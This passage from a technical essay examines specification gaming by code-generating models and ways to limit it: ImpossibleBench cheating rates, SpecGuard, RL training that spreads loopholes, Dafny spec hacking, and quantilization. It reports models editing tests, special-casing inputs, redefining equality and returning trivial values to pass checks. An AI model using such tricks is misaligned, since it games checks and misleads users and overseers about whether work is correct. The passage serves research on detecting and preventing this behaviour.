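Researchers have also built coding tasks with a = 0 on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* adapts the benchmarks LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (issues from real software repositories). A language model alters the tests so that they conflict with the written task. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so f(2) must equal both 4 and 5.

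The researchers define the cheating rate as the pass rate on these altered tasks, since a correct program should fail. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that passed with the original fix or with no fix. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but the researchers instructed them to follow the description and not to edit the tests.

GPT-5's cheating rate was 76% on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% on the conflicting ones, and 2.9% on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. One plausible reason for the gap between the two SWE-bench rates is that a program can pass a one-off test by treating one input as a special case, while no ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input. To pass a conflicting test, a model has to write something more elaborate, such as code that counts calls and changes its answer on the second one, or code that redefines equality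 so that every comparison succeeds.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Editing a test changes the specification, so only some of these passes are unintended outputs in the sense used here. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the special-casing.

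More attempts produced more cheating, as the a = 0 case predicts. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. If a workload had equal numbers of both kinds of task, and every pass on an ordinary task were intended, the unintended share of passes would rise from 29% to 31%.

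Instructions had a larger effect. A prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test reduced its cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks to 1%, from over 85% under looser prompts. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 flag the problem and end the attempt, instead of having to either exploit a loophole or fail the tests, reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

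Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The same fix is hardly possible in formal verification, because a generator needs access to the specification to prove that a program meets it.

More recently, *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reported a cheating rate of 81% on SWE-bench for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper gives no sample size or protocol for this figure, so it doesn't establish that Sol cheats more than GPT-5, but it suggests that the behavior persists in newer models.

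Both studies use test suites, so their rates don't apply to formal checks. No output could satisfy a formal specification that required f(2) to be both 4 and 5.

### Finding impossible tasks before the search

SpecGuard is mainly meant to detect such contradictions before a coding agent starts work. Biyani and Dvijotham call a task *conflicted* when no implementation can satisfy both its description and its tests. In SpecGuard, one agent writes a Lean specification from the description and the code, without seeing the tests. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects them to the specification. If the specification and the translated tests conflict, Lean can certify that no program satisfies both.

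Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 57.0% of the conflicts, wrongly cleared 8.1% of the tasks, and reached no conclusion on the rest. It also raised a false alarm on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks. A simpler method, a majority vote over five direct judgments by the same model, detected slightly more conflicts (60.2%) but wrongly cleared all the others.

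A developer could withhold every task that SpecGuard flags or can't decide. This would remove about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. The ratio of conflicted to sound tasks among the remaining tasks would be roughly a tenth of its original value.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checks behavior that the description never mentions. One description is about stacking matrices, for example, but the altered test changes an expected value in a matrix multiplication. A program that returns the wrong product is still wrong, but it doesn't violate the written description, so "impossible" is too strong a word for some of these tasks.

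The Lean certificates can themselves be unintended outputs. In one task, the altered test required an error where the description specified none. The model's specification could not represent an error, so the connecting code returned "false" without reading what the test required. Lean accepted the certificate, although it proved nothing about the test. In a manual audit of 60 certificates, 52 were faithful to the task, 2 were weak, and 6 were spurious.

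### When a better generator lowers the share

The audit also provides some evidence that more capable generators can produce fewer unintended outputs. All 30 audited certificates from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The pass rates don't show this difference, because all four models obtained certificates on 47% to 51% of tasks. With only 15 audited certificates per model, the shares of faithful certificates are very uncertain.

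Stroebl and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that weaker models produced more false positives on HumanEval. Their strongest model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and the programs only had to pass tests. The SpecGuard audit is too small to confirm that the pattern still holds, but it involves current models and a formal check.

On a single task, the unintended share can be written as

b/(a + b) = 1/(1 + a/b).

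The share of unintended outputs falls exactly when a new generator increases a by a larger factor than b. Unintended outputs are the majority when a/b is less than 1. On an impossible task, a/b stays at zero, so a more capable generator can increase only b. This helps explain why more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench but had fewer false positives on HumanEval, where they could solve most of the problems.

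The overall share across several tasks can rise even if a/b improves on every task. The table compares three invented generators, each drawing once per task on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

| Generator | Easy tasks: a, b | Hard tasks: a, b | Overall unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.0002 | 0.000001, 0.0001 | 0.15% |
| Second | 0.8, 0.0004 | 0.01, 0.1 | 11% |
| Third | 0.9, 0.0003 | 0.8, 0.01 | 0.6% |

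From the first generator to the second, a/b doubles on the easy tasks and grows tenfold on the hard ones. The overall share rises by much more, from 0.15% to 11%, because the first generator almost never passes a hard task, while the second passes 11% of them, mostly through loopholes. The third can usually find the intended solution, so the share falls.

On any given task, a passing output from the second generator is more likely to be intended than one from the first. A developer who looked only at the overall share might miss this and go back to the first generator. It would be better to keep the second and withhold or review the hard tasks, where most of its passing outputs are loopholes.

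## Training a model against a formal check

A developer whose generator rarely passes the check can train it on the check's results until it passes more often. Training changes a and b, so the unintended share can change even on a single task. Whether it rises or falls depends on how likely each passing output was before training and on how much the tasks have in common.

### From verdicts to updates

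*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* trains a language model on rewards that a program computes, such as the verdict of a formal check. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of drafts for one task from the current model.
2. Run the check on each draft, and assign a reward of 1 to drafts that pass and 0 to the rest.
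3. Subtract the group's average reward from each draft's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the draft's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that drafts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If two drafts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing draft gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing draft gets −0.58. Merge sort and the empty-list routine both get +1.73, because the check accepts both.

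If all the drafts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Tan notes that a group of G drafts contains both kinds with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the pass rate. With eight drafts, this is 99% when p = 0.5 but only 8% when p = 0.01.

On a hard task, the only passing outputs in the few informative groups may be loopholes. Suppose each output has probability a = 0.0001 of being an intended solution and b = 0.02 of being an unintended one. A group of eight contains at least one unintended solution 15% of the time and an intended one 0.08% of the time. Early in training, nearly every update on this task makes the loophole more likely.

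### One task: the likeliest passing output gains

The simplest model of this process gives every possible output i its own adjustable score θᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ).

Let Cᵢ be 1 if output i passes and 0 if it fails. The current pass rate is then V = Σᵢ πᵢCᵢ. Before training, π equals γ and V equals p. Assume training follows the exact gradient of V, without sampling noise.

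Raising θᵢ increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and decreases every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on the passing outputs gives

∂V/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(Cᵢ − V).

The score of a passing output therefore rises at the rate πᵢ(1 − V). The log-odds of two outputs, log(πᵢ/πⱼ), equal θᵢ − θⱼ, so for two passing outputs

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = (πᵢ − πⱼ)(1 − V).

The more likely of the two passing outputs becomes even more likely relative to the other, and the change slows as the pass rate approaches 100%. Moya and colleagues give the same equation for a task with one intended solution, one unintended output and one failing output. On a single task, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this process but not its path.

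So training on verdicts alone doesn't preserve the original odds, as the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective does. The equation also compares individual outputs, not the totals a and b, and this can make a large difference. Suppose a = 0.2, a single loophole has probability 0.01, and 1,000 equally likely failing drafts share the remaining 0.79. The table follows the unintended share in two cases. In one, the intended solution is a single program. In the other, there are 100 versions of it with probability 0.002 each. (The shares are easy to calculate because exp(−θᵢ) falls by the same amount for every passing output.)

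| Pass rate reached | Unintended share, one intended program | Unintended share, 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (before training) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99.7% |

Intended solutions are 20 times as likely as the loophole in total, but with 100 versions of the intended solution, the loophole is five times as likely as any one version. Its probability therefore grows relative to that of each version. Drawing from γ until an output passes would give an unintended share of 4.8% in both cases.

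*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, 2025) found a similar pattern in formal theorem proving. GRPO reinforced proofs that were already likely and did little to reinforce rare ones. The trained model solved some problems with fewer samples, but did worse overall than the original model did with more samples. Adding an extra reward for unlikely proofs that pass the check improved the results. This reward is harmless when the theorem is stated correctly, because any valid proof will do. Under a weak program specification, though, it would also reinforce rare programs that exploit a loophole.

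The 100-version case exaggerates what happens in a neural network, which has no separate parameter for each program. Versions of merge sort share most of their code, so rewarding one should make the others more likely too. Shared parameters help the intended solution here, but they can also help a loophole that works on many tasks.

### A trick shared across tasks

Suppose a developer trains a model on K tasks with weak specifications. The intended solution to each task k has its own score θₖ. One trick, such as returning the simplest value of the right type, passes the check on every task, and its score φ is shared across all of them. On each task, the model currently produces the intended solution with probability a and the trick with probability b. The score of a failing draft stays fixed.

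Each task raises its own θₖ at the rate a(1 − V). But φ gets a contribution of b(1 − V) from every task, so it rises at the rate Kb(1 − V). The log-odds of the trick against the intended solution therefore change at the rate

(Kb − a)(1 − V),

and the trick gains whenever K is greater than a/b. The table starts from a = 0.1 and b = 0.001, which puts this threshold at 100 tasks.

| Tasks sharing the trick | Unintended share before training | At a 50% pass rate | At a 99% pass rate |
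|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 88% | 99.9% |

With 1,000 tasks, the trick ends up dominating even though the intended solution starts out 100 times as likely on every task. Averaging the reward over tasks instead of summing it slows the change in both scores equally and does not change these results.

The model favors the trick by assuming that intended solutions share no skills and that every specification is weak. In practice, intended solutions to different tasks often draw on common skills, such as writing a correct loop. If each such skill serves M tasks, the trick gains only when Kb > Ma, so it has to be more widely useful than the skills it competes with. Some tasks also have sound specifications, on which the trick fails, and each of these specifications lowers φ at the rate bV. If b and V are the same for all K weak and N sound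 specifications, φ rises only while the pass rate is below K/(K + N). For example, if 9% of the specifications are weak, roughly the figure that Bursuc and colleagues estimated, the trick stops spreading once the pass rate reaches 9%. However, a language model can read each specification and may learn to use the trick only where it works, in which case the sound specifications would no longer limit its spread.

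Moya and colleagues' general condition covers any pattern of shared parameters. For the intended solutions, the unintended outputs and the failures, let g_I, g_U and g_F be the gradients of the logarithm of each group's total probability, and let r be the current unintended share. When training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate, r grows exactly when

(g_U − g_I) · (g_I − g_F) + r‖g_U − g_I‖² > 0.

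The first term is positive when the parameter changes that favor intended solutions over failures also favor unintended outputs over intended solutions. It can also be negative, which can stop the growth. The second term is never negative and increases with r, so a loophole that is already common tends to spread further.

The researchers tested the theory on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failures, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the model then passed 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. In the theory's one-task model, by contrast, two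 equally likely outputs stay equally likely. A plausible explanation for the difference is that copying is the same action on every prompt, while the correct digits vary.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a comparable shortcut in tasks that ask for a general logical rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed each train's label instead, which satisfied a check that only compared labels. The researchers didn't see this in models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. These models differ in many other ways, but controlled training experiments also support the conclusion that the training causes the shortcut. Training against the label check produced it, and requiring the answer to also work on a logically equivalent version of the task eliminated it.

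Other loopholes don't spread during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) fixed the design and main analyses in advance and trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python problems. One version of each model received rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from about a hundred additional tests per problem. In the first model family, about half of the programs that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the additional ones were really wrong. Yet over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed flat in two families and fell in the third. On held-out problems, the two versions of the first model scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

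The untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no sign of a trick that a model could learn on one task and use on another. That fits the shared-trick model, although such small models may also be too weak to find a shared trick.

### Training on weak Dafny specifications

Tan ran the closest available experiment to the one the argument describes, using a formal verifier, fixed specifications and a reward for passing. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications and kept another 265 for validation. He used GRPO with eight drafts per problem and no KL penalty. A draft received a reward of 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Drafts also received 0 if they changed the preconditions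 or postconditions, or bypassed verification with a statement such as `assume false`.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 after 430 steps, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the training reward reached 0.752. Credit for compiling accounts for little of the rise in validation reward. If a fraction v of the drafts verified and all the others compiled, the reward would be v + 0.1(1 − v), so at least 53% of the drafts must have verified to reach 0.581. Before training, at most 2.2% can have verified.

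These figures don't separate a from b. The validation problems came from the same source as the training problems, so a trick that worked on weak training specifications could also raise the validation reward.

Tan logged the model's outputs for five validation problems throughout training and inspected them to see how the model was passing. The outputs quickly became short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. One of the five problems was the packing problem described earlier, which the model passed with the unintended output `result := 0`.

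Another problem asked for the area of a farm left over after roads take up some of the land. Its specification contained a helper function that computed this area, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program just called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, because the model didn't have to work out the algorithm. The problem is therefore useless as a test of programming ability, but the program still returns the right area, which is the intended solution for a user who wanted that number. Training on such problems therefore raises a, not b.

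Tan classified the passing outputs for only five problems in the validation set, too few to estimate what share of passing outputs are unintended solutions. The run shows that a model can keep using a loophole throughout training against a verifier without the reward curve revealing it. This isn't enough to conclude that loopholes account for most of the improvement.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny problems in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark for difficulty, for faithfulness to the written task, and for how much of the solution the specification revealed. He kept 1,149 of the 2,334 problems. In a new run on them, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097.

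We can't tell from the drop from 0.581 to 0.247 how much of the first result came from loopholes, because the filter also removed the easiest problems, the new set included other kinds of problems, and the model had to answer in a different format. The reward was also lower at the start, before training could have taught the model a trick. Harder problems also produce more groups in which every draft fails, which gives the model less to learn from.

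A third run used a larger, 30-billion-parameter model and let it revise each program up to three times after reading the verifier's messages. The share of held-out problems it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Verifier feedback can therefore still raise the pass rate after filtering, but because Tan changed the model and the setup together, we can't tell from this run which of them helped.

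### What an audit of the specification can detect

Ma and colleagues trained models of up to 35 billion parameters with stronger protections. They froze every specification, audited every submission for tampering, and kept a small KL penalty. Their reward also gave partial credit for each proof obligation a program met, so a group of failed attempts could still be informative.

On held-out DafnyBench tasks, which require both a program and its proof, the largest model's verified rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. An otherwise identical run with a plain pass/fail reward reached 71.0%. At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to nearly zero.

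But the audit can't detect that the supplied specification was itself too weak. In Tan's packing problem, where the contract required only `result >= 0`, a program that returns 0 would pass the audit and earn the full reward. A stricter comparison wouldn't help, since the submitted specification is already identical to the supplied one.

The problem is different when the model writes the specification, because the training code can reject some weak specifications by inspection. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty clauses such as `ensures true`, which could otherwise score higher than a meaningful specification that fails verification. This rule catches clauses that are always true, but it would not catch a weak clause such as `result >= 0`, which excludes some programs.

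Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no monitor that uses only the records of a training run can tell whether every passing output is intended. If two versions of a run use the same check, and some passing outputs are unintended in only one of them, the check still returns the same verdicts in both. The model therefore receives the same updates, and the developer collects the same records. A person who reads the original task description has information that the records lack, and can see that a zero is not enough to solve a packing problem.

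Even partial information of this kind can be enough. In the digit experiment, the researchers labeled a random quarter of the passing answers as correct or incorrect and used the labels to steer updates away from the incorrect ones. The model then answered correctly 95.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% without the labels. This is a favorable case, because the trick was easy to recognize and the labels were accurate.

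Ma and colleagues also used information from outside the specification. In one experiment, an agent had to fix a real issue in a Python project and submit both a patch to the project's code and a separate verified program that modeled the required behavior. The project's own tests, which the agent never saw, determined whether the patch resolved the issue. Over training, the share of held-out issues the agent resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

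Those tests were part of the reward. The agent could not see them, but they graded every patch during training, and resolving an issue earned a bonus of 3, compared with 2 for full verification. The 109 issues used for evaluation were not among the training issues, so memorized tests do not explain the improvement. But every run included the tests in the reward, so the result shows the combined effect of the formal check and hidden tests, and the formal check's own contribution to the patches is unknown.

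The improvement also came from the run in which a second model, trained earlier to write proofs, helped complete the proofs. Without that help, the resolved share went from 62.4% to a best value of 68.8%, with no statistically significant trend. These rates also don't show what share of the verified programs were unintended solutions, because the tests ran on the patch and the verifier checked only the model accompanying the patch. A patch could fail the project's tests even if the verified program was exactly what its author wanted.

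### Before and after reasoning training

Developers usually train models on large collections of mathematics and coding problems, then use the models on other tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether this training makes models exploit flawed checks they didn't train on. It compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1. In each pair, the second model came from further training of the first, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning.

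Their eight settings have no formal specifications. In two, a model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In another, the model must summarize an empty file, and a script checks only that the summary exists and has the right format. Others involve sales quotas, customer ratings and multiple-choice questions.

In all four pairs, the model with the additional training exploited the flaws more often. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%; a 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in training.

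The rates support the idea that training can raise b on unfamiliar tasks, but they don't show that the unintended share rises on tasks a model can solve properly. In the two settings with a faulty test, a is zero, as it is on ImpossibleBench. Part of the increase also comes from greater competence, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading commercial models' training data, so they couldn't tell how much exploitation comes from loopholes rewarded in training and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

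They also varied how much each model reasons before it answers, without changing its parameters. All six models in this comparison exploited the flaws more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models exploited the flaws at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. If reasoning multiplies a by A and b by B, these results suggest that B is often somewhat above 1, but they provide no estimate of A.

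## Quantilizing over verified outputs

A developer who keeps the fastest of many verified programs may get one that is fast because it skips the work. Taking the first program that passes avoids that risk but gives up the chance of a faster one. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called *quantilization*, which chooses at random from the top few percent of a base distribution γ. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, suggests a γ that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. For verified programs, the ordinary drafts of a programmer or a language model can serve as the base distribution.

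### How a quantilizer chooses

A *quantilizer* needs a base distribution γ, a utility that ranks the outputs, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. (Earlier sections used q for the distribution of returned outputs. Here it is a number, and Q stands for the distribution.) It chooses in three steps:

1. List the outputs from the highest utility to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities under γ, until the total reaches q. If the last output would take the total past q, count only the part that fits.
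3. Return one of the counted outputs at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

In the earlier sorting example, γ gives merge sort a probability of 0.23, bubble sort 0.01, the empty-list routine 0.01 and failing drafts 0.75. Here the utility ranks passing programs by speed and puts all failures last.

| q | Empty list | Merge sort | Bubble sort | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 23% | 1% | 75% |
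| 0.25 | 4% | 92% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With q = 1 the quantilizer simply samples from γ, and as q approaches zero it turns into a maximizer.

Taylor's bound follows from the procedure. Step 2 counts at most γ(x) for any output x, and step 3 divides what it counted by q, so

Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

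Σₓ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σₓ γ(x)c(x).

As MIRI puts it, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as relying on γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If the cost is 1 for an unintended output and 0 for everything else, the bound becomes

P(unintended output) ≤ b/q.

In the table, b is 0.01, so the bound is 10% at q = 0.1 and 50% at q = 0.02. The quantilizer reaches the bound in both cases because the empty-list routine is the fastest program.

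The quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose 1% of outputs do 100 units of harm and another 1% do 100 units of unexpected good. The average cost under γ is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could return only the harmful ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if both the harm and the unexpected good are unlimited, only sampling from γ itself has any guarantee. Counting unintended outputs avoids this problem because each one counts as 1 and nothing counts as less than 0.

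### The sense in which it is optimal

Suppose the developer knows only that the cost is never negative, and wants the average cost to be at most 1/q times the average under γ, whatever the cost turns out to be. Of all the ways of choosing an output that guarantee this, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

To see why, consider a cost function that is 1 for a single output x and 0 for all others. The guarantee must hold for this cost too, so Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q. The same holds for every x, so no output can receive more than 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this cap by giving the highest-ranked outputs the most probability allowed until the total reaches 1. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) restates the result as the best lower bound on true performance.

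A penalty on KL divergence gives no such guarantee because, as in an earlier example, a search can make a rare loophole 10,000 times as likely with a divergence of only 0.12 bits.

"Optimal" here means optimal for someone who knows very little. A developer who knows that the empty list is wrong should remove the loophole by adding a clause to the specification. The result is useful for loopholes that nobody has thought of.

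Carey also tried the idea on three simulated control tasks, using recordings of human play as γ and a flawed score as the utility. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning on the flawed scores led to poor true performance on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey built these quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring recordings, so they only approximated Q, and the guarantee doesn't cover an approximation.

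### When passing is the utility

The simplest way to combine a quantilizer with a formal check is to set the utility to 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest. All passing outputs then tie for the highest utility and have total probability p under γ. With q = p, the quantilizer samples only passing outputs, in proportion to their probability under γ. Drawing from γ until an output passes gives the same distribution, so the unintended share is exactly b/p.

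This design therefore gives no more protection than ordinary resampling. Unlike a bare instruction to find something that passes, though, it specifies precisely which passing output to expect. MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, or accepting anything good enough. A search that accepts any passing sort could return the empty-list solution every time and still be satisficing.

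If q is larger than p, the quantilizer sometimes returns a failed draft, but the share among passing drafts stays at b/p. If q is smaller than p, the result depends on how the quantilizer breaks ties among passing drafts. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which studies quantilizers among other decision rules, gives a formula that divides probability among tied drafts in proportion to the base distribution, so the share remains b/p for every q below p. Carey, following Taylor, allows any order among ties. The general bound b/q holds in both cases.

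But b/q can be much larger than b/p. In the sorting example with q = 0.01, breaking ties in favor of shorter programs would return the empty list every time, compared with 4% of the time under random tie-breaking. A rule for breaking ties among passing outputs is a secondary objective, even if the developer chose it only for convenience. When every passing output has the same utility, setting q below p brings no benefit.

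### Verifying first, then choosing by speed

A more useful design verifies the drafts first and then quantilizes among those that pass, with speed as the utility. Let r be the fraction of passing outputs, by probability, from which it chooses. An unintended output has probability b/p among the passing ones, and the quantilizer can multiply this by at most 1/r, so

unintended share ≤ (b/p)/r.

This is the same as quantilizing over all of γ with q = rp and failures ranked last.

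In the earlier example of extremal Goodhart effects, a is 0.1, b is 0.000001, and every unintended output is faster than every intended one. About one in 100,000 passing drafts is unintended. The fastest 1% of 100,000 passing drafts contains 1,000 drafts, including the unintended one, so a random choice among them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning it.

| Fraction r | Unintended share |
|---|---|
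| 1 | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 99.999% |

In the same example, best-of-ten-million sampling returned an unintended output 99.995% of the time. Quantilizing with r = 0.01 reduces that risk to 0.1%, and the developer still gets a program faster than 99% of passing drafts.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizing with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random choice is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any of them. The table shows that the heap must also stay large after the ranking, since at r = 0.00001 little more than the rotten apple remains.

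A developer who can tolerate an unintended share of τ should choose r no smaller than (b/p)/τ, which requires at least an upper estimate of b/p. Setting the cutoff as a speed instead of a fraction is riskier. A one-millisecond limit could correspond to r = 0.1 on one task and r = 0.00001 on another, and on some tasks no real sort may be that fast.

The cap also applies to good outputs. In the earlier variant, where some exceptional intended solutions were faster than any loophole, a quantilizer with r = 0.01 would return one of them only 0.01% of the time, and 0.1% of its outputs would still be unintended. In that variant, best-of-a-hundred-million would return exceptional solutions more often and unintended ones less often. The quantilizer protects a developer who doesn't know whether such solutions exist.

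The repair tool Prophet applies a similar idea in practice. It ranks passing patches by how closely they resemble human ones, but it picks the top-ranked patch instead of sampling.

### Keeping the best of a limited number

A plain best-of-n search has a similar bound, even without the random choice. Its chance of returning an unintended output is at most 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, the formula from the earlier example, which is never more than nb.

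With b = 0.000001 and n = 1,000, the risk bound nb is 0.1%, the same as for the quantilizer with r = 0.01. About 100 of the 1,000 drafts pass, and the developer keeps the fastest of them, so the only randomness is in generating the drafts. The protection comes from limiting how strongly the search selects. Best-of-ten-million is dangerous because nb is then 10, and a probability bound above 1 rules nothing out.

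A mixed procedure shows how the two are related. Collect N passing drafts, rank them by speed, and return one of the fastest k at random. The pool contains N · b/p unintended drafts on average, and each of them has at most a 1/k chance of being returned. The unintended share is therefore at most

(N · b/p)/k,

which equals (b/p)/r if r = k/N. This holds for any pool size, so the developer needs no separate estimate of where the top 1% begins. The table gives three ways of choosing with r = 0.01 when about one draft in ten passes. The average position is measured from the fastest end of all the passing outputs that γ can produce.

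| Passing drafts (N) | Chosen from the fastest (k) | Draws needed, on average | Average position of the returned program | Bound on the unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | top 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | top 0.55% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | top 0.505% | 0.1% |

An exact quantilizer's output would rank in the top 0.5% on average. It does better than the best of 100 because the fastest of 100 drafts falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. This fits Taylor's optimality result, which compares strategies with the same guarantee. But improving the average rank from the top 0.99% to the top 0.55% takes ten times as many draws, and many developers would reasonably settle for the best of 100.

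### What it costs to sample

Developers can quantilize over verified programs without training anything new. If the generator serves as γ, they can draw drafts, verify them and rank those that pass. Quantilizers in general have a reputation for being hard to build. LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* describes them as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in the comments of Forethought's newsletter calls how to train one an open problem.

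The price is the number of draws. Drawing until something passes takes 1/p draws on average. If the developer already knows the speed that marks the top fraction r, drawing until a passing draft reaches that speed takes

1/(rp) = 1/q

draws on average. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.01, that is 1,000 draws. If verification takes one minute and speed tests take a second, the developer can time each draft first and verify only the fast ones, since the order of the two tests doesn't affect which drafts satisfy both.

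A hard task can require too many draws to be practical. With a pass rate of one in a million and r = 0.01, the average is 100 million draws. *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning* (Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, 2016) covers problems where the programs consistent with the specification sometimes had a total prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ or less, which means at least 10¹⁵ draws on average. The paper's base distribution halves a program's probability for each additional bit of length, and its specifications were mostly a few input-output examples.

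They started from a constraint solver, a program that can find passing outputs directly but in no guaranteed order. To turn it into a sampler, they encoded each program as a string of bits and added random parity constraints. Each constraint picks some of the bits at random and specifies whether their sum must be even or odd. About half of the programs satisfy each constraint, regardless of what they do, so after enough constraints only a few remain, and the sampler picks one at random. Extra bits give shorter programs more copies in the pool, and a final rejection step corrects most of the remaining error. One sample took 21 to 84 seconds on average for text-editing programs and about 8 to 26 minutes for sorting routines.

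So a developer can sometimes sample from γ's passing outputs even when drawing from γ until one passes would take far too long. But the result is only as good as γ. A base distribution that favors short programs also favors the empty-list routine, so sampling from it accurately would return that routine far more often than sampling from a programmer's drafts would.

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) applies a similar idea to a powerful optimizer that the user doesn't trust. The user picks a random hash function, which assigns each possible output one of m values, and accepts only outputs with one particular value. If D dangerous outputs pass verification, the chance that any of them has that value is at most D/m. Suppose a trillion outputs pass, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and m is 100 million. Then the chance that any dangerous output is accepted is at most 1 in 100,000,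 while about 10,000 passing outputs remain for the optimizer to find.

If m is about as large as the passing set, roughly one random output remains, and the method approximates a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over passing outputs. This distribution is a poor choice for programs. Long and Rinard found hundreds of wrong patches for each correct one, so a uniform choice among passing patches would usually return a wrong one. Fischer describes a weighted version that can approximate other base distributions.

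A generator could also pad the empty-list routine with comments until its hash passed, which in effect gives the loophole unlimited copies. Ellis and colleagues avoid one form of this problem by fixing the value of every unused bit, so that each program has a single encoding. A developer using hashes would need a similar standard form for programs, and even then there may be many ways to write the same loophole.

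### The bounded-output objection

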